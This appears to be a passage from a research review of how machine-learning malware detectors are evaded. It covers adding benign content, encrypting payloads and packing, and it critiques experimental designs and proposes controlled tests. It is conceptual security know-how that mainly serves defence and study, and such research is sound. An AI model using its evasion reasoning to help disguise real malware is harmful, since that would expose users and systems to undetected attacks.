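*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) provides better evidence of a conflict between detection and robustness. It compares detectors built on EMBER, a large public feature set, with detectors built on features that the researchers picked by hand. With EMBER, every malicious file in the attack evaded a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file like the most similar known ones. With the hand-picked features, the same type of classifier reached 93.5% robustness. The paper's explanation is that a large number of features gives the detector more information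 but also gives an attacker more fragile features to exploit. That trade-off is between kinds of input, whereas the three networks in the Salento experiment all read byte images, so the experiment provides at most a weak hint that greater accuracy brings greater fragility among such networks.

### How well the design supports the claim

Catalano and colleagues took the payloads from the training set because a network should recognise a file it has trained on more easily than a new one. They call this the best case for the network and the worst for the attacker. That is true of an unaltered file, but encryption removed the bytes that the network had learned from, so the advantage was probably slight. Taking the goodware content from the test set was a more useful precaution, because the networks cannot simply have memorised those programs.

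Even so, the goodware content came from the same kind of source as the training goodware. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) finds that collecting goodware this way introduced some bias into nearly all the work it cites, except studies by companies with private data. Raff and colleagues found the same bias in detectors that had learned to recognise files "from Microsoft". According to *Mal2GCN* (2021), such detectors are much easier to evade, since simple Windows-related features can be enough to make malware look harmless.

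If the Salento networks had learned to recognise "programs that come with an operating system", content from such programs would be unusually effective at deceiving them. The researchers' Windows goodware included applications, so the bias may be milder than it would be with system files alone. But they did not examine which parts of the images determined the verdicts or test the networks on goodware from other sources. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure was due to byte-image networks in general and how much to this training data.

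Catalano and colleagues can fairly answer that they meant to test detectors built the way researchers usually build them. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) confirm that such weaknesses are widespread. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. In 60% of the papers the data did not represent the real problem well enough, and in 20% the system could learn from artefacts that had nothing to do with security. An attack that works on detectors with these faults is a good reason to doubt the published accuracy figures, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would work on a detector trained on millions of varied files.

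The Salento researchers explain how a byte becomes a pixel but not whether they resized or truncated files to fit the network's input, which makes the result harder to interpret. If they truncated the files, a network may have classified some masked files without receiving every part. Alkhateeb and colleagues, who use byte images to detect packing, at least specify how they set the image's width and fill its last row.

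Other work suggests that resizing can matter a lot. *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* uses a baseline network that shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. This network sorted 96.3% of ordinary malware files into the correct one of nine families, but its accuracy fell to 22.8% when the researchers padded the files with zeros to well over a hundred times their average size. *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, a bachelor's thesis, reports that a network trained on 224-by-224 pictures does not work reliably on pictures that have lost detail through shrinking and enlarging.

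A masked file is always larger than the malware inside it, so size could explain some of the failure in the Salento experiment. Size alone is unlikely to explain evasion rates close to 100%, because the enlargement in the other test was far more extreme and that test contained no goodware that a network could have confused with malware. But the experiment has no control for size, such as malware enlarged by the same amount with neutral content. It also doesn't separate the effects of the researchers' two changes, because they report no results for encrypted malware without goodware content, or for goodware content combined with malware in its ordinary form.

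The attack tests contained no goodware, so they measured only evasion. This is a minor gap in the first round, because the networks were unchanged and their false positive rates on the ordinary test files still applied. It matters more in the follow-up, in which the researchers retrained the networks on masked files. Evasion fell sharply for some networks but not for others, and a network that had only become more likely to flag any file as malware would also appear to have improved.

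Catalano and colleagues describe how the restoring program is supposed to work, but they do not report running the 591 and 487 masked files or checking that they still behaved like the original malware. The evasion rates are still valid measurements of the networks, since a static detector's verdict does not depend on whether a file runs. But because a masked file that fails to restore its payload does no harm, the rates are less complete as evidence of a practical threat.

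The first round also does not test the polymorphic side of the method. The networks had not been trained on masked files of any kind, so a single fixed form for each piece of malware would have been just as new to them. The changing form would matter against a defender who had already collected masked files and used them to write signatures or train a network.

The researchers did not test their files on any commercial antivirus product. Arp and colleagues found that 47% of the papers they checked evaluated a system only in the laboratory without discussing its practical limits. In the Salento experiment, each network classified a file on its own from a single picture, whereas in the commercial setup that Vhito and colleagues describe, a learned model is only one of several stages.

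## Why benign content can outweigh malicious content, and encryption can hide it

In 2022, Catalano and colleagues tested malware that had been encrypted and masked with goodware content. The goodware content added evidence that a file was harmless, while encryption hid the malicious content. Either change might make a detector miss the file. A detector can in principle learn to give malicious content more weight if that content is still readable. If it is encrypted, a static detector must rely on something else, such as signs of the encryption itself.

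Researchers call an evasion attempt additive if it only adds content and leaves the malicious content visible. Such attacks are older than neural malware detectors, as *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) recounts. More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past filters by adding a few words common in legitimate email. Šrndić and Laskov later inserted content into malicious PDFs and lowered their scores on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs, from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

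### How a summed score loses evidence

Herzog and colleagues explain why adding harmless content works so well. They experimented on Android apps, using detectors that take sets of features as input, not byte images. A feature is a text string that a program extracts from the app, such as a permission the app requests or a system function it calls. The order of the features doesn't matter, only which ones are present.

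Many detectors of this kind start by adding up weights. If *S* is the set of features in an app and *V* is the set of features the detector knows from training, the sum is

*r* = Σ *w*ₛ, over every feature *s* that is in both *S* and *V*.

In the simplest detectors, each feature has one weight *w*ₛ, and the malware score is *r* plus a constant. In a neural network, each feature has a list of weights, so the first layer produces a list of sums, which the researchers call channels. Their starting point, a 2017 network called DeepDrebin, has 200 channels. They rewrote a trained DeepDrebin as an explicit sum over features, without retraining it, and got exactly the same results.

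A feature outside *V* adds nothing to the sum, even if it is strong evidence of malice. This affects much of each app, because the 10,000 features that most of the tested detectors share include a median of only 28% of an app's strings in the training year.

Adding benign features can defeat a summed score through cancellation or accumulation. In cancellation, a malicious feature may raise a channel that counts towards malware, while the added benign features have negative weights in the same channel and lower its total. If the total falls far enough, the network sets the channel to zero, and later layers receive no trace of the malicious feature.

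Many benign features, each with a small weight, can add up to a large total in a channel that counts towards harmlessness, even if the first layer has no negative weights. The malicious evidence remains intact in its own channels, but the rest of the network gives the larger total more influence on the verdict. One strong feature and many weak ones can also produce the same total, so later layers cannot tell them apart from the total alone.

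Herzog and colleagues measured both effects under attack. In DeepDrebin, the channels that count towards malware were active 28% of the time before the attack and 13% afterwards, which shows cancellation. They then built networks that keep only the largest contribution to each channel. Adding features to the input of such a network cannot lower a channel, and the activity of the malware channels stayed the same. But the activity of the channels that count towards harmlessness rose from 63% to 71%, which was enough for most attacks to succeed.

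Against an attacker who knew the whole model, replacing the sum with the maximum in an otherwise identical network only reduced the average share of detected malware that then evaded it from 99.9% to 99.5%. When the researchers instead added random code fragments from harmless apps, without using any knowledge of the detector, the same change reduced evasion from 66.1% to 48.5%. The random test is probably closer to the Salento experiment, whose description doesn't mention tuning the goodware content to a particular network.

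The remaining weakness is in the last layers, where a higher value in a channel can still lower the score. Herzog and colleagues designed their detector, MalSets, to prevent this. But their attacks only add features, and they treat removing or disguising malicious features as out of scope. Encryption hides malicious features from a detector that reads bytes, so their account explains only the effect of the goodware content.

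### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a file's features and flags the file if the total is above 0. A malicious feature scores +4 and each benign feature scores −0.5. These numbers are invented, and real detectors have thousands of weights. A malicious program starts with one malicious feature and two benign ones.

| Version of the program | Visible malicious features | Benign features | Score | Verdict |
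|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Malware |
| Eight benign features added | 1 | 10 | 4 − 5 = −1 | Harmless |
| Malicious feature hidden | 0 | 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Harmless |
| Both changes | 0 | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | Harmless |

Each change lowers the score by 4, which is enough to flip the verdict. Testing only the last version would reveal a missed detection, but not which change caused it.

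Suppose the defender retrains the detector to ignore benign features. The program with eight added features scores 4, and the detector flags it again. The two versions with a hidden malicious feature score 0, the same as an empty file. Lowering the threshold to catch them would not solve the problem, because the detector would also flag every harmless program without malicious features.

The change can also cause false alarms on benign programs. A backup tool might encrypt files, as ransomware does, and so have the same malicious feature along with ten benign ones. The original detector scores it −1 and lets it through, but the retrained detector scores it 4 and flags it as malware. Detectors learn to count benign evidence because it helps them avoid such mistakes.

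Hiding a malicious feature can also make a file look suspicious in a new way. *Beyond the Wrapper* found that 85 to 90% of the features its classifiers relied on most had nothing to do with malicious behaviour, and many of them were traces of packing. Suppose the detector in the example also gives +3 to any file with encrypted content. The version with only a hidden malicious feature then scores 2, and the detector flags it. The version that also contains goodware content scores −2 and still passes. Goodware content may therefore matter even when encryption completely hides the malware, because it can outweigh the suspicion that the encryption causes.

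### Tests that only added benign content

*Feature-level Malware Obfuscation in Deep Learning* (Dillon, 2020) is an early test of benign content on its own. It covers malware combined with large amounts of harmless code, as when an attacker hides malicious functions inside a useful app. Dillon used 89,678 Android apps, 61,180 harmless and 28,498 malicious, and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to testing. The detector was a network with 20 layers of 1,024 units each. Its inputs were permissions, calls to system and library functions (API calls), and intents, which are requests that apps send to each other or to the system.

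To imitate the combined malware, Dillon added the features of randomly chosen harmless apps to the malicious apps in the test set, without selecting features for their effect on the network. The evasion rate on API calls, which had given the best results on ordinary apps, rose from 3% to 55%.

Accuracy fell by only about 15%, which understates the failure because malware made up only 32% of the apps. At that share, a 52-point rise in the evasion rate lowers accuracy by about 16.5 points. Dillon also reports that the false positive rate worsened by one or two per cent. This is odd, because the test changed only the malicious apps, and an unchanged network should classify the harmless ones as before.

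Dillon then retrained the network on malicious apps with added benign features, using a new random mixture in each pass through the data. With all three kinds of features, the retrained network did almost as well on the combined malware as the original had on ordinary malware. With permissions or intents alone, it did considerably worse. Dillon argues that the network learned to ignore how much benign content an app has and to respond only to the presence of malicious features, much like the retrained detector in the worked example.

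This recovery depends on Dillon's stated assumption that malware cannot ultimately hide its permissions, intents and API calls from the Android system. A detector that reads a file's raw bytes cannot rely on this, because encryption changes those bytes. The test is also limited as evidence about real apps, because Dillon changed lists of features without building working apps from them, and a random split does not show how the network would perform on newer malware.

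A more recent experiment found the same weakness in a very different kind of detector. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, gave language models a text summary of each Windows file, listing its imported functions, text strings and other facts from static analysis. These models answer a fixed question about a text with a probability. One detector combines a model's answers to 32 questions about possible malicious behaviours, another uses the model's internal numerical representation of the summary, and a third uses both.

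The researchers padded the summaries with harmless material and left the malicious evidence in place. The table shows how many of 111 malicious files each detector caught, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | No padding | 5% padding | 25% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to 32 questions | 87 | 70 | 46 |
| Internal representation | 98 | 71 | 56 |
| Both | 101 | 95 | 70 |

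At 25% padding, only about 4% of individual answers changed, but detection fell steeply because many small shifts in the same direction pushed files below the threshold. This looks like accumulation, although these detectors do more than add up weights. Padding changed none of the answers when the model was asked directly whether a file was malicious, but that question was a poor way of detecting malware even without padding.

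Ordinary malware also contains material that makes it look benign. In a separate test on older malware, Basciano and colleagues removed the text strings and section names from the summaries. The detector that uses the internal representation then caught 61.34% of the malware, up from 52.63%. Its false positive rate also rose, from 1.17% to 2.58%, so the strings had been helping it recognise goodware.

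### What changes when the file becomes a picture

Adding content to a malware file can change how the original malware appears in the file's byte image, whereas adding an entry to a list of features leaves the other entries unchanged.

One reason is that the picture is divided into rows, and the row width determines which bytes end up above and below each other. Raff and colleagues point out that this width is an arbitrary choice. Under the sizing rule that Nataraj and colleagues used in 2011, larger files get wider pictures. A malicious program that grows past one of the size limits therefore gets a new row width, which gives its original bytes different neighbours above and below even if the bytes themselves haven't changed. A network that learned the old texture may no longer recognise the malware.

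Even without added content, a square filter on a byte image combines bytes from distant parts of the file. Ponte and colleagues conclude that arranging bytes in rows gives no spatial advantage. They add that inserted content tends to form contiguous blocks, which disrupt the convolutions and easily mislead the classifier. In their benchmark, an image classifier scored only 0.01 out of 1 for robustness.

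Large blocks of goodware also shrink the malware's share of the image. A one-megabyte malicious file fills a 256 by 256 image at 16 bytes per pixel. With three megabytes of goodware added, each pixel stands for 64 bytes, and the malware fills only a quarter of the image, with a quarter of the detail it had before.

*High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* measured this loss for an example file using mutual information, which quantifies how much one thing reveals about another. A version of the image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels kept 14.6% of the information in the original. Shrinking also blends byte values, and Raff and colleagues object that the blended values are meaningless because bytes are codes, not quantities.

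How much the added content matters then depends on how the network combines its responses across the picture. In their standard forms, two of the three Salento networks, ResNet50v2 and InceptionV3, average each filter's responses over the whole picture before the final layer. If the malware fills a share *p* of the picture, the average is roughly

*a* = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *g*,

where *m* is the filter's average response to the malware and *g* its average response to the goodware content. When *p* is a quarter, the goodware has three times as much influence as the malware. MalConv keeps only each filter's largest response, so added content cannot dilute a strong response elsewhere in the file. It can still produce strong responses of its own that the final layers count as evidence of harmlessness.

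In byte images, goodware content adds evidence of harmlessness and probably also erases some of the malicious evidence by shrinking and rearranging the malware in the image, even without encryption.

### Testing each effect alone

The Salento experiment tested only files with both added benign content and encryption, so measuring how much each contributed would require separate tests on the same malware and the same networks. Those tests would also need a version with neutral filler, because size matters so much in byte images, and goodware treated the same way, because encryption can itself look suspicious.

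| Test files | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Malware in its ordinary form | How much malware each network detects without any change |
| Malware with readable goodware content added | The effect of goodware content without encryption |
| Malware with the same amount of neutral filler | How much of that effect comes from size alone |
| Encrypted malware without goodware content | The effect of encryption alone |
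| Encrypted goodware, with and without other goodware content | Whether the network treats encryption itself as a sign of malware |

This approach has a precedent in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), which proposed testing detectors by applying one kind of change at a time to files with known labels and measuring how far accuracy falls. The paper compared MalConv, four commercial antivirus products and a byte n-gram detector on about 80,000 test files.

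One of their experiments separates the effect of hiding malicious evidence from the effect of adding benign evidence. For each malicious file, the researchers looked for a small region that strongly influenced the n-gram detector's verdict and overwrote it, once with random bytes and once with a passage from a harmless training file. Both versions remove the same malicious evidence, but only the harmless passage adds benign evidence, so a difference between the two results would measure what the benign content contributes.

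Fleshman and colleagues also tested packing alone, using the common packer UPX on both malware and goodware. Packed programs behave as before, but a static detector cannot read their instructions without unpacking them first, so the researchers expected packing to greatly hinder MalConv and the n-gram detector. Because they packed the goodware too, they could also check whether a detector flags files merely for being packed. But UPX leaves recognisable traces, so the results may not carry over to malware encrypted in a less familiar way.

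Tests on the Salento networks would have to report raw scores, the values a network computes before converting them into probabilities, as well as evasion rates. If goodware content alone and encryption alone each produced 100% evasion, as in the worked example, the rates would not show which had the stronger effect. The margins that Catalano and colleagues report would not help much, because they cluster near −1. For a single file, a margin of −0.999995 means that the raw goodware score is about 12.9 higher than the raw malware score, while a margin of −0.996308 means that it is only about 6.3 higher.

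With raw scores, the researchers could compare the drop from both changes with the sum of the two separate drops. These match in the worked example (4 + 4 = 8) but may differ in a real network. If the combined drop is much larger, the two changes reinforce each other, perhaps because the goodware content outweighs the signs that the encryption leaves.

The answer would also show which defences are worth trying. If readable goodware content alone caused most of the failures, a detector that doesn't let added content lower its score, or one that works at full resolution, could catch much of the malware that was missed. If encryption alone caused them, these detectors would have no readable malicious content to detect.

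## Whether an encrypted payload gives the malware away

A masked file with an encrypted payload still contains a block of data that makes no sense as program code, and a small readable program that decrypts it. If these parts are rare in harmless files, a detector could flag masked files without knowing anything about the payload. Raff and Nicholas suggest that obfuscation, the deliberate disguise of a program's contents, may itself be a sign of malware, but they say the question needs more study. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) cites a figure from the WildList, a register of malware in circulation, that 92% of packed programs hide harmful behaviour.

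But a lot of goodware is packed too. Among files that a security company collected from its customers over about three years, 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the goodware was packed. If those shares are typical, the 92% figure holds only for a collection with nearly eight malicious files for each harmless one. On a machine where one file in 10,000 is malicious, only about one packed file in 6,700 would be malware.

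### What classifiers learn from packed files

The company's figures appear in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, a 2020 study by Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues. They believe it is the first comprehensive test of how packing affects classifiers that use only static features. They started with 50,724 Windows programs found in circulation, of which 4,396 were harmless and unpacked, 12,647 were harmless and packed, and 33,681 were malicious and packed. They then ran these programs through nine widely used packers and their own encryption tool, which produced another 341,444 files.

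The classifiers used 56,543 features, including header fields, imported functions, text strings and short byte sequences. Aghakhani and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier, including MalConv, and found similar patterns. They report mainly on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how much packed malware and packed goodware each classifier flagged. The last row covers six commercial antivirus engines.

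| Classifier | Tested on | Malware flagged | Goodware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on packed malware and unpacked goodware | Packed files in circulation | 96.2% | 23.4% |
| Trained on malware and goodware from one packer | New files from the same packer | 91.2–97.3% | 3.5–9.9% |
| Trained on eight packers | Files from the ninth packer | 95.5–98.0% | 5.2–83.1% |
| Trained on all nine packers | Packed files in circulation | 58.2% | 7.3% |
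| Six commercial engines | Files from all ten tools | 66.1–91.2% | 67.3–91.6% |

The first classifier was trained without any packed goodware, and it wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed goodware as malware, compared with 2.64% of unpacked goodware. It had partly learned to treat packing as a sign of malware, as Fleshman and colleagues had warned in 2018.

A classifier can also learn to associate particular packers with malware. Aghakhani and colleagues trained one on benign programs packed with four packers and malware packed with the other five, then tested it with the packers swapped. Its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, far below chance, because it was recognising the packer.

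The second row is the best evidence that packing doesn't hide everything. Every file had gone through the same packer, so the classifier could not separate the classes by packing alone, yet it still did fairly well. The researchers found that packers leave parts of the original program in place. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each library the program uses. A classifier given only the imports of UPX-packed files was right 89.11% of the time.

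The traces that survive packing need not reflect what a program does. For eight of the nine packers, the most useful header field for classification was the size of the program's initialized data. Malware had larger values than goodware with some packers and smaller values with others, so it is hard to see the field as a sign of harmful behaviour.

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) also finds that static models can detect real malware protected by off-the-shelf packers, but warns that newer tools could target such models. Results for unfamiliar packers support the warning. When Aghakhani and colleagues left each of nine packers out of the training data in turn, the classifier wrongly flagged 43.65%, 47.49% and 83.06% of the goodware packed with three of them as malware. Even after training on all nine, it missed 41.84% of the packed malware in circulation,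 which often uses custom packers.

Their own encryption tool comes closest to the Salento payloads, because it encrypts the whole program and adds the same small program each time to restore it. The classifier reached 72.67% accuracy on these files, but only because the harmless programs in the collection were larger, which affected both file size and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look). Without those two features, and with the remaining features chosen from a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The classifier could detect that the files were encrypted but could not distinguish the malicious ones from the harmless ones.

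The six commercial engines also seem to have barely distinguished malicious files from harmless ones when both were packed with ordinary packers. Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 malicious and 6,000 harmless files for each packer to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. For each engine and packer, the shares of malicious and harmless files flagged differed by at most about two percentage points. One engine flagged 81.68% of the malicious files packed with PELock and 81.48% of the harmless ones. The test dates from February 2019, and the engines may have improved since.

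These false alarms can also spread to new classifiers, because many researchers take their labels from VirusTotal. If its engines wrongly flag packed goodware, that goodware is labeled malware in the training data, and the classifier learns the same mistake. A test that uses the same labels will then count the mistake as correct.

Adding packed goodware to the training data may only replace one shortcut with another. *Beyond the Wrapper* re-examined the data from 2020 by training classifiers on six mixtures of 8,792 files. Half of each mixture was packed malware, and the packed share of the goodware rose in steps from none to all. With no packed goodware, the classifiers relied mostly on a short string that a common compiler leaves in unpacked programs. Once the mixtures included packed goodware, the classifiers relied mostly on traces of digital certificates, which were more common in goodware,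 and they still did so when every file was packed.

Exempting signed software to avoid false alarms could let malware through. A certificate is some evidence of who published a program, but Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware such as Stuxnet and Flame had valid signatures.

### What packing does to a byte image

Most of these results come from classifiers that use lists of features. Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, tested a CNN on byte images. They trained it to sort 15,605 malicious Windows programs into 15 families, then altered the programs with two tools. One replaced individual instructions with equivalent ones, a simple form of metamorphism. The other, UPX, worked on only about a quarter of the files and on none in four of the families.

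The table gives the results before and after the researchers added altered copies to the training data. Precision is the share of files assigned to a family that really belong to it. The F1 score combines precision with the share of each family's files that the network finds.

| Test files | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, with altered copies | F1, ordinary training | F1, with altered copies |
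|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.4% | 93.8% | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| Instructions replaced | 93.2% | 93.5% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Packed | 39.5% | 63.5% | 35.7% | 51.1% |

Replacing instructions made little difference, because the changes were too small and scattered to affect the textures the network responds to. Repeating the replacement two or three times made no significant difference either. The tool made only basic changes, so these results don't show that the network can withstand metamorphic malware in general.

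Packing with UPX changed the image's size and most of its content. Maps of the regions that influenced the network showed that it then relied less on the top of the image, where the header is, and more on the bottom. The bottom was one of the few areas that still looked the same, because UPX copies any data stored after the last section unchanged.

Brosolo and colleagues report that the extra training improved accuracy on packed files by about 30%. They do not specify whether they mean percentage points, and the table has no accuracy figures to check. Precision rose by 24 points, a relative gain of 61%, and F1 rose by 15.4 points, a relative gain of 43%, so neither matches the reported figure. The closest match is the share of lost F1 that the network recovered. Packing had lowered F1 by 52.1 points, and the extra training restored 15.4 of them, or 30%. That may be a coincidence, since the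 researchers describe a gain in accuracy, not F1.

Whichever figure is used, the network recovered only partly, even though training and testing used the same packer. The experiment measured how well the network tells malware families apart and included no goodware, so it gives no information about false alarms. A network that puts a file in the wrong family could also still recognise it as malware.

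### Detecting packing

Two studies from late 2025 trained networks to recognise packed files rather than malware. Alkhateeb and colleagues used byte images of 9,420 packed and 9,420 unpacked Windows programs, with each group roughly half malware and half goodware. They trained two CNNs, VGG16 and DenseNet121, on 70% of the files, validated on 15% and tested on the remaining 15%, and repeated the experiment five times.

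On average, VGG16 missed 4.77% of packed files and wrongly labelled 2.24% of unpacked files as packed. DenseNet121 missed 5.75% and wrongly labelled 1.95%. These are good results for a first filter, but they measure only how well the models detect packing, whether or not a file is malicious, so packed goodware labelled as packed counts as a success.

The collection has 9,599 harmless programs, of which 4,889 are packed, and 9,241 malicious ones, of which 4,531 are packed. A malware detector that flagged every packed file and nothing else would flag 49% of the malware and 51% of the harmless programs, which is slightly worse than chance.

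Alkhateeb and colleagues also tested the networks on a packer that was not in the training data, using 2,866 packed and 3,661 unpacked harmless programs. They report that VGG16 missed only a few of the packed files, while DenseNet121 missed more and was less confident. They plot individual scores without giving error rates, which makes the results hard to compare with the main test.

The other study, by Li, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, starts from a weakness of the usual test for packing, which is entropy. For a stretch of bytes in which value *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

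*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Byte entropy is 0 if all the bytes are the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. Encrypted data usually comes close to 8, and many tools treat anything above 7 as packed. But some harmless files contain compressed pictures with high entropy, and some packers produce output with low entropy.

Their model, Pack-ALM, looks at the order of the bytes as well. It first translates the whole file into processor instructions, including the parts that are not code. Real code gives sensible sequences, ordinary data such as text gives odd but fairly regular ones, and packed data gives nonsense. The researchers trained a language model on about 236 million instructions from unpacked harmless programs, then trained it to label each stretch of a file as code, ordinary data or packed data. A simpler classifier uses these labels to decide whether the whole file is packed.

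| Method | Unpacked goodware labelled as packed | Ordinary packed files found | Low-entropy packed malware found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack-ALM | 0.30% | 99.05% | 95.32% |
| Detect It Easy (signatures) | 0% | 87.63% | 0.96% |
| Entropy of at least 7 | 17.26% | 76.35% | 0.03% |

The columns cover 9,828, 3,776 and 13,553 files. Pack-ALM wrongly labelled 29 of the unpacked harmless programs, mostly because they contained compressed or encrypted images and other resources. A version that used a CNN for the final decision wrongly labelled 5.28%, so the low rate depends partly on that step.

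This is strong evidence that an unreadable block is detectable even when its entropy is low. But neither study tested masked files, which are partly filled with goodware content. The Pack-ALM paper found that packed data typically makes up about 80% of a packed program, and its classifier learned from such programs. The classifier's accuracy on files with a much smaller packed share is unknown. Even a correct label would only justify a closer look, such as unpacking the file or running it in isolation.

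### A paired test without packed goodware

Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues (2026) test malware detection more directly in *Delphi Scanner*. Their scanner gives a CNN the ordered list of functions that a Windows program imports. They trained and tested it on 190,364 files, and it reached 95.35% accuracy. Its false positive rate was 4.0%, or 758 false alarms among the 19,037 harmless test files. The paper lists 2.0% because it divides the false alarms by all 38,073 test files.

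To measure the effect of packing, the researchers took 106 malicious programs packed with UPX and unpacked each one. The scanner detected 97.16% of the unpacked versions and 92.08% of the packed ones. Because both groups contain the same malware, differences between malware families cannot explain the gap.

The packed figure of 92.08% doesn't match any whole number of files out of 106. The nearest are 97 files (91.51%) and 98 (92.45%). It does match 93 out of 101, which would make sense if five packed files had dropped out of the analysis, but the researchers mention no such exclusion. In any case, the gap is only about five percentage points on a small sample.

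Brahimi and colleagues think the imports of a packed file still carry some useful signal, although they mostly belong to the unpacking routine. The scanner may have used what UPX leaves of the original imports, which Aghakhani and colleagues showed to be informative. Or it may have learned that the imports of an unpacking routine usually mean malware, in which case it would also flag harmless programs packed with UPX. The paired test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it included no packed goodware. The only related example is a harmless browser installer with high entropy, which the scanner correctly let through, but one file is too few to estimate a false positive rate.

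### The false positive evidence that would settle the dispute

Most of these studies do not report the false positive rate on packed goodware alone, and an overall rate can hide it. If a test has 1,000 harmless files and ten of them are packed, a detector that flags every packed file and nothing else would have a false positive rate of only 1%, yet it would be wrong about all the packed goodware.

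A convincing test would put malware and goodware through the same packers, keep some packers out of the training data, and report the share of each class flagged at one fixed threshold. The labels should come from observed behaviour or known origin, because antivirus engines may themselves mistake packing for malice. A detector that flagged 95% of the packed malware and 1% of the packed goodware would be detecting something related to malice, whereas one that flagged 95% of both would be detecting packing.

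Encryption probably doesn't give away malware that is completely encrypted, since in the experiment with the researchers' own tool the classifier did no better than guessing once the incidental differences were gone. Flagging such files could still be worthwhile if harmless programs almost never take this form. A detector that does so can stay within the usual limit of 1% false positives only if fewer than one harmless program in 100 has an encrypted block and a restoring program of the kind it flags. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the limit falls to about one in 11,000 for half of the alarms to be correct.

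The 50% figure for packed goodware can't settle this question because it includes simple compression and well-known commercial packers, which a detector could learn to accept. Goodware that is fully encrypted and also mixed with content from another program is surely much rarer. Counting such files in a large, representative sample of harmless software, including installers, games and copy-protected programs, would show whether this combination is rare enough to justify an alarm.

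## Evasion as an adversarial-robustness problem

According to Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that neural networks can misclassify deliberately altered inputs. Grosse and colleagues later found the same weakness in malware detectors. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, and a model's resistance to these inputs its adversarial robustness. Catalano and colleagues viewed their own experiment as a test of adversarial robustness. This approach provides useful definitions and a way to compare detectors, but much of it comes from work on images, and some of it does not apply to programs.

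### From pictures to programs

In Park and Yener's definition, *f* is a classifier, *x* an ordinary input and *δ* a change to it. The altered input *x*′ is an adversarial example if

*x*′ = *x* + *δ*, *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *ε*.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and *ε* limits that size. For a picture, the size might be the largest change to any pixel. If *ε* is 3 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, no pixel can change by more than two levels. A person would still see the same picture, so its correct label stays the same, and a new label from the network must be a mistake.

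A program's correct label depends on what the program does, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether that behaviour has changed. An image is still valid if one pixel is slightly too bright, but Park and Yener point out that altering a single byte can produce a bad instruction and break a program. Several megabytes of added content may leave the program's behaviour unchanged if none of it runs. The change also doesn't have to be hard to notice, since users don't read the bytes of their programs.

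Some researchers still keep the changes small. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021) use the title of their paper, *Adversarial EXEmples*, as the name for Windows malware carefully altered to evade a learned detector while preserving its malicious function. For most of the classifiers they tested, their altered files differed from the originals in roughly 2% of the input bytes.

The masked files from Salento changed the classifier's verdict, as the definition of an adversarial example requires, but the changes did not stay within any small limit. Catalano and colleagues encrypted the whole malicious program and added content from another one. Yet they describe adversarial examples as changes that the human eye cannot perceive, and write that their method exploits the sensitivity of CNNs to small perturbations.

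### Feature space and problem space

An attacker can try to alter the numbers that a model receives or the file they are computed from. Researchers call the set of all possible model inputs the feature space and the set of all actual files the problem space. For pictures the difference hardly matters, because altered pixel values are an altered picture. For an Android app, an altered list of features is not an app, and there may be no working app with exactly those features. Park and Yener therefore distinguish evasive lists of features, which pose no immediate threat, from evasive programs, which do.

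Pierazzi and colleagues described how the two spaces are related in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), and Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues published an extended version under the same title in 2025. A realistic attack has to satisfy four constraints. The table shows how they apply to the 2022 masked files.

| Constraint | What it requires | The masked files |
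|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change to a real file | The researchers did make the files |
| Preserved semantics | The altered program passes the same automated tests of behaviour as the original | The researchers report no such tests |
| Plausibility | The altered program looks realistic to a person who inspects it | The researchers report no inspection, and a large unreadable block might look odd |
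| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives the processing that a defender is likely to do before classification | The researchers report no such test |

Pierazzi and colleagues write the last constraint as **A**(**T**(*z*)) = **T**(*z*), where *z* is the original program, **T** the attacker's change and **A** any expected processing step, such as removing code that can never run. The step must leave the altered program unchanged. They give the example of a malicious-PDF detector that had learned to rely on font objects, which an attacker can easily fake and a defender can easily strip out. An evasion that depends on such a feature will probably stop working once the defender improves the detector.

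The constraints also make an attack's effect hard to predict. To add one function call to an app, for instance, an attacker also has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on. Each of these additions can change other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Those changes can raise or lower the classifier's score.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to a file's features flips a detector's verdict, no permitted change to the file can flip it either. The reverse does not hold, because an evasive list of features may correspond to no working program. For this reason, Herzog and colleagues treat attacks on features alone as only a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. Dillon's 2020 test of Android apps was an attack of this kind, since it changed lists of features without building apps.

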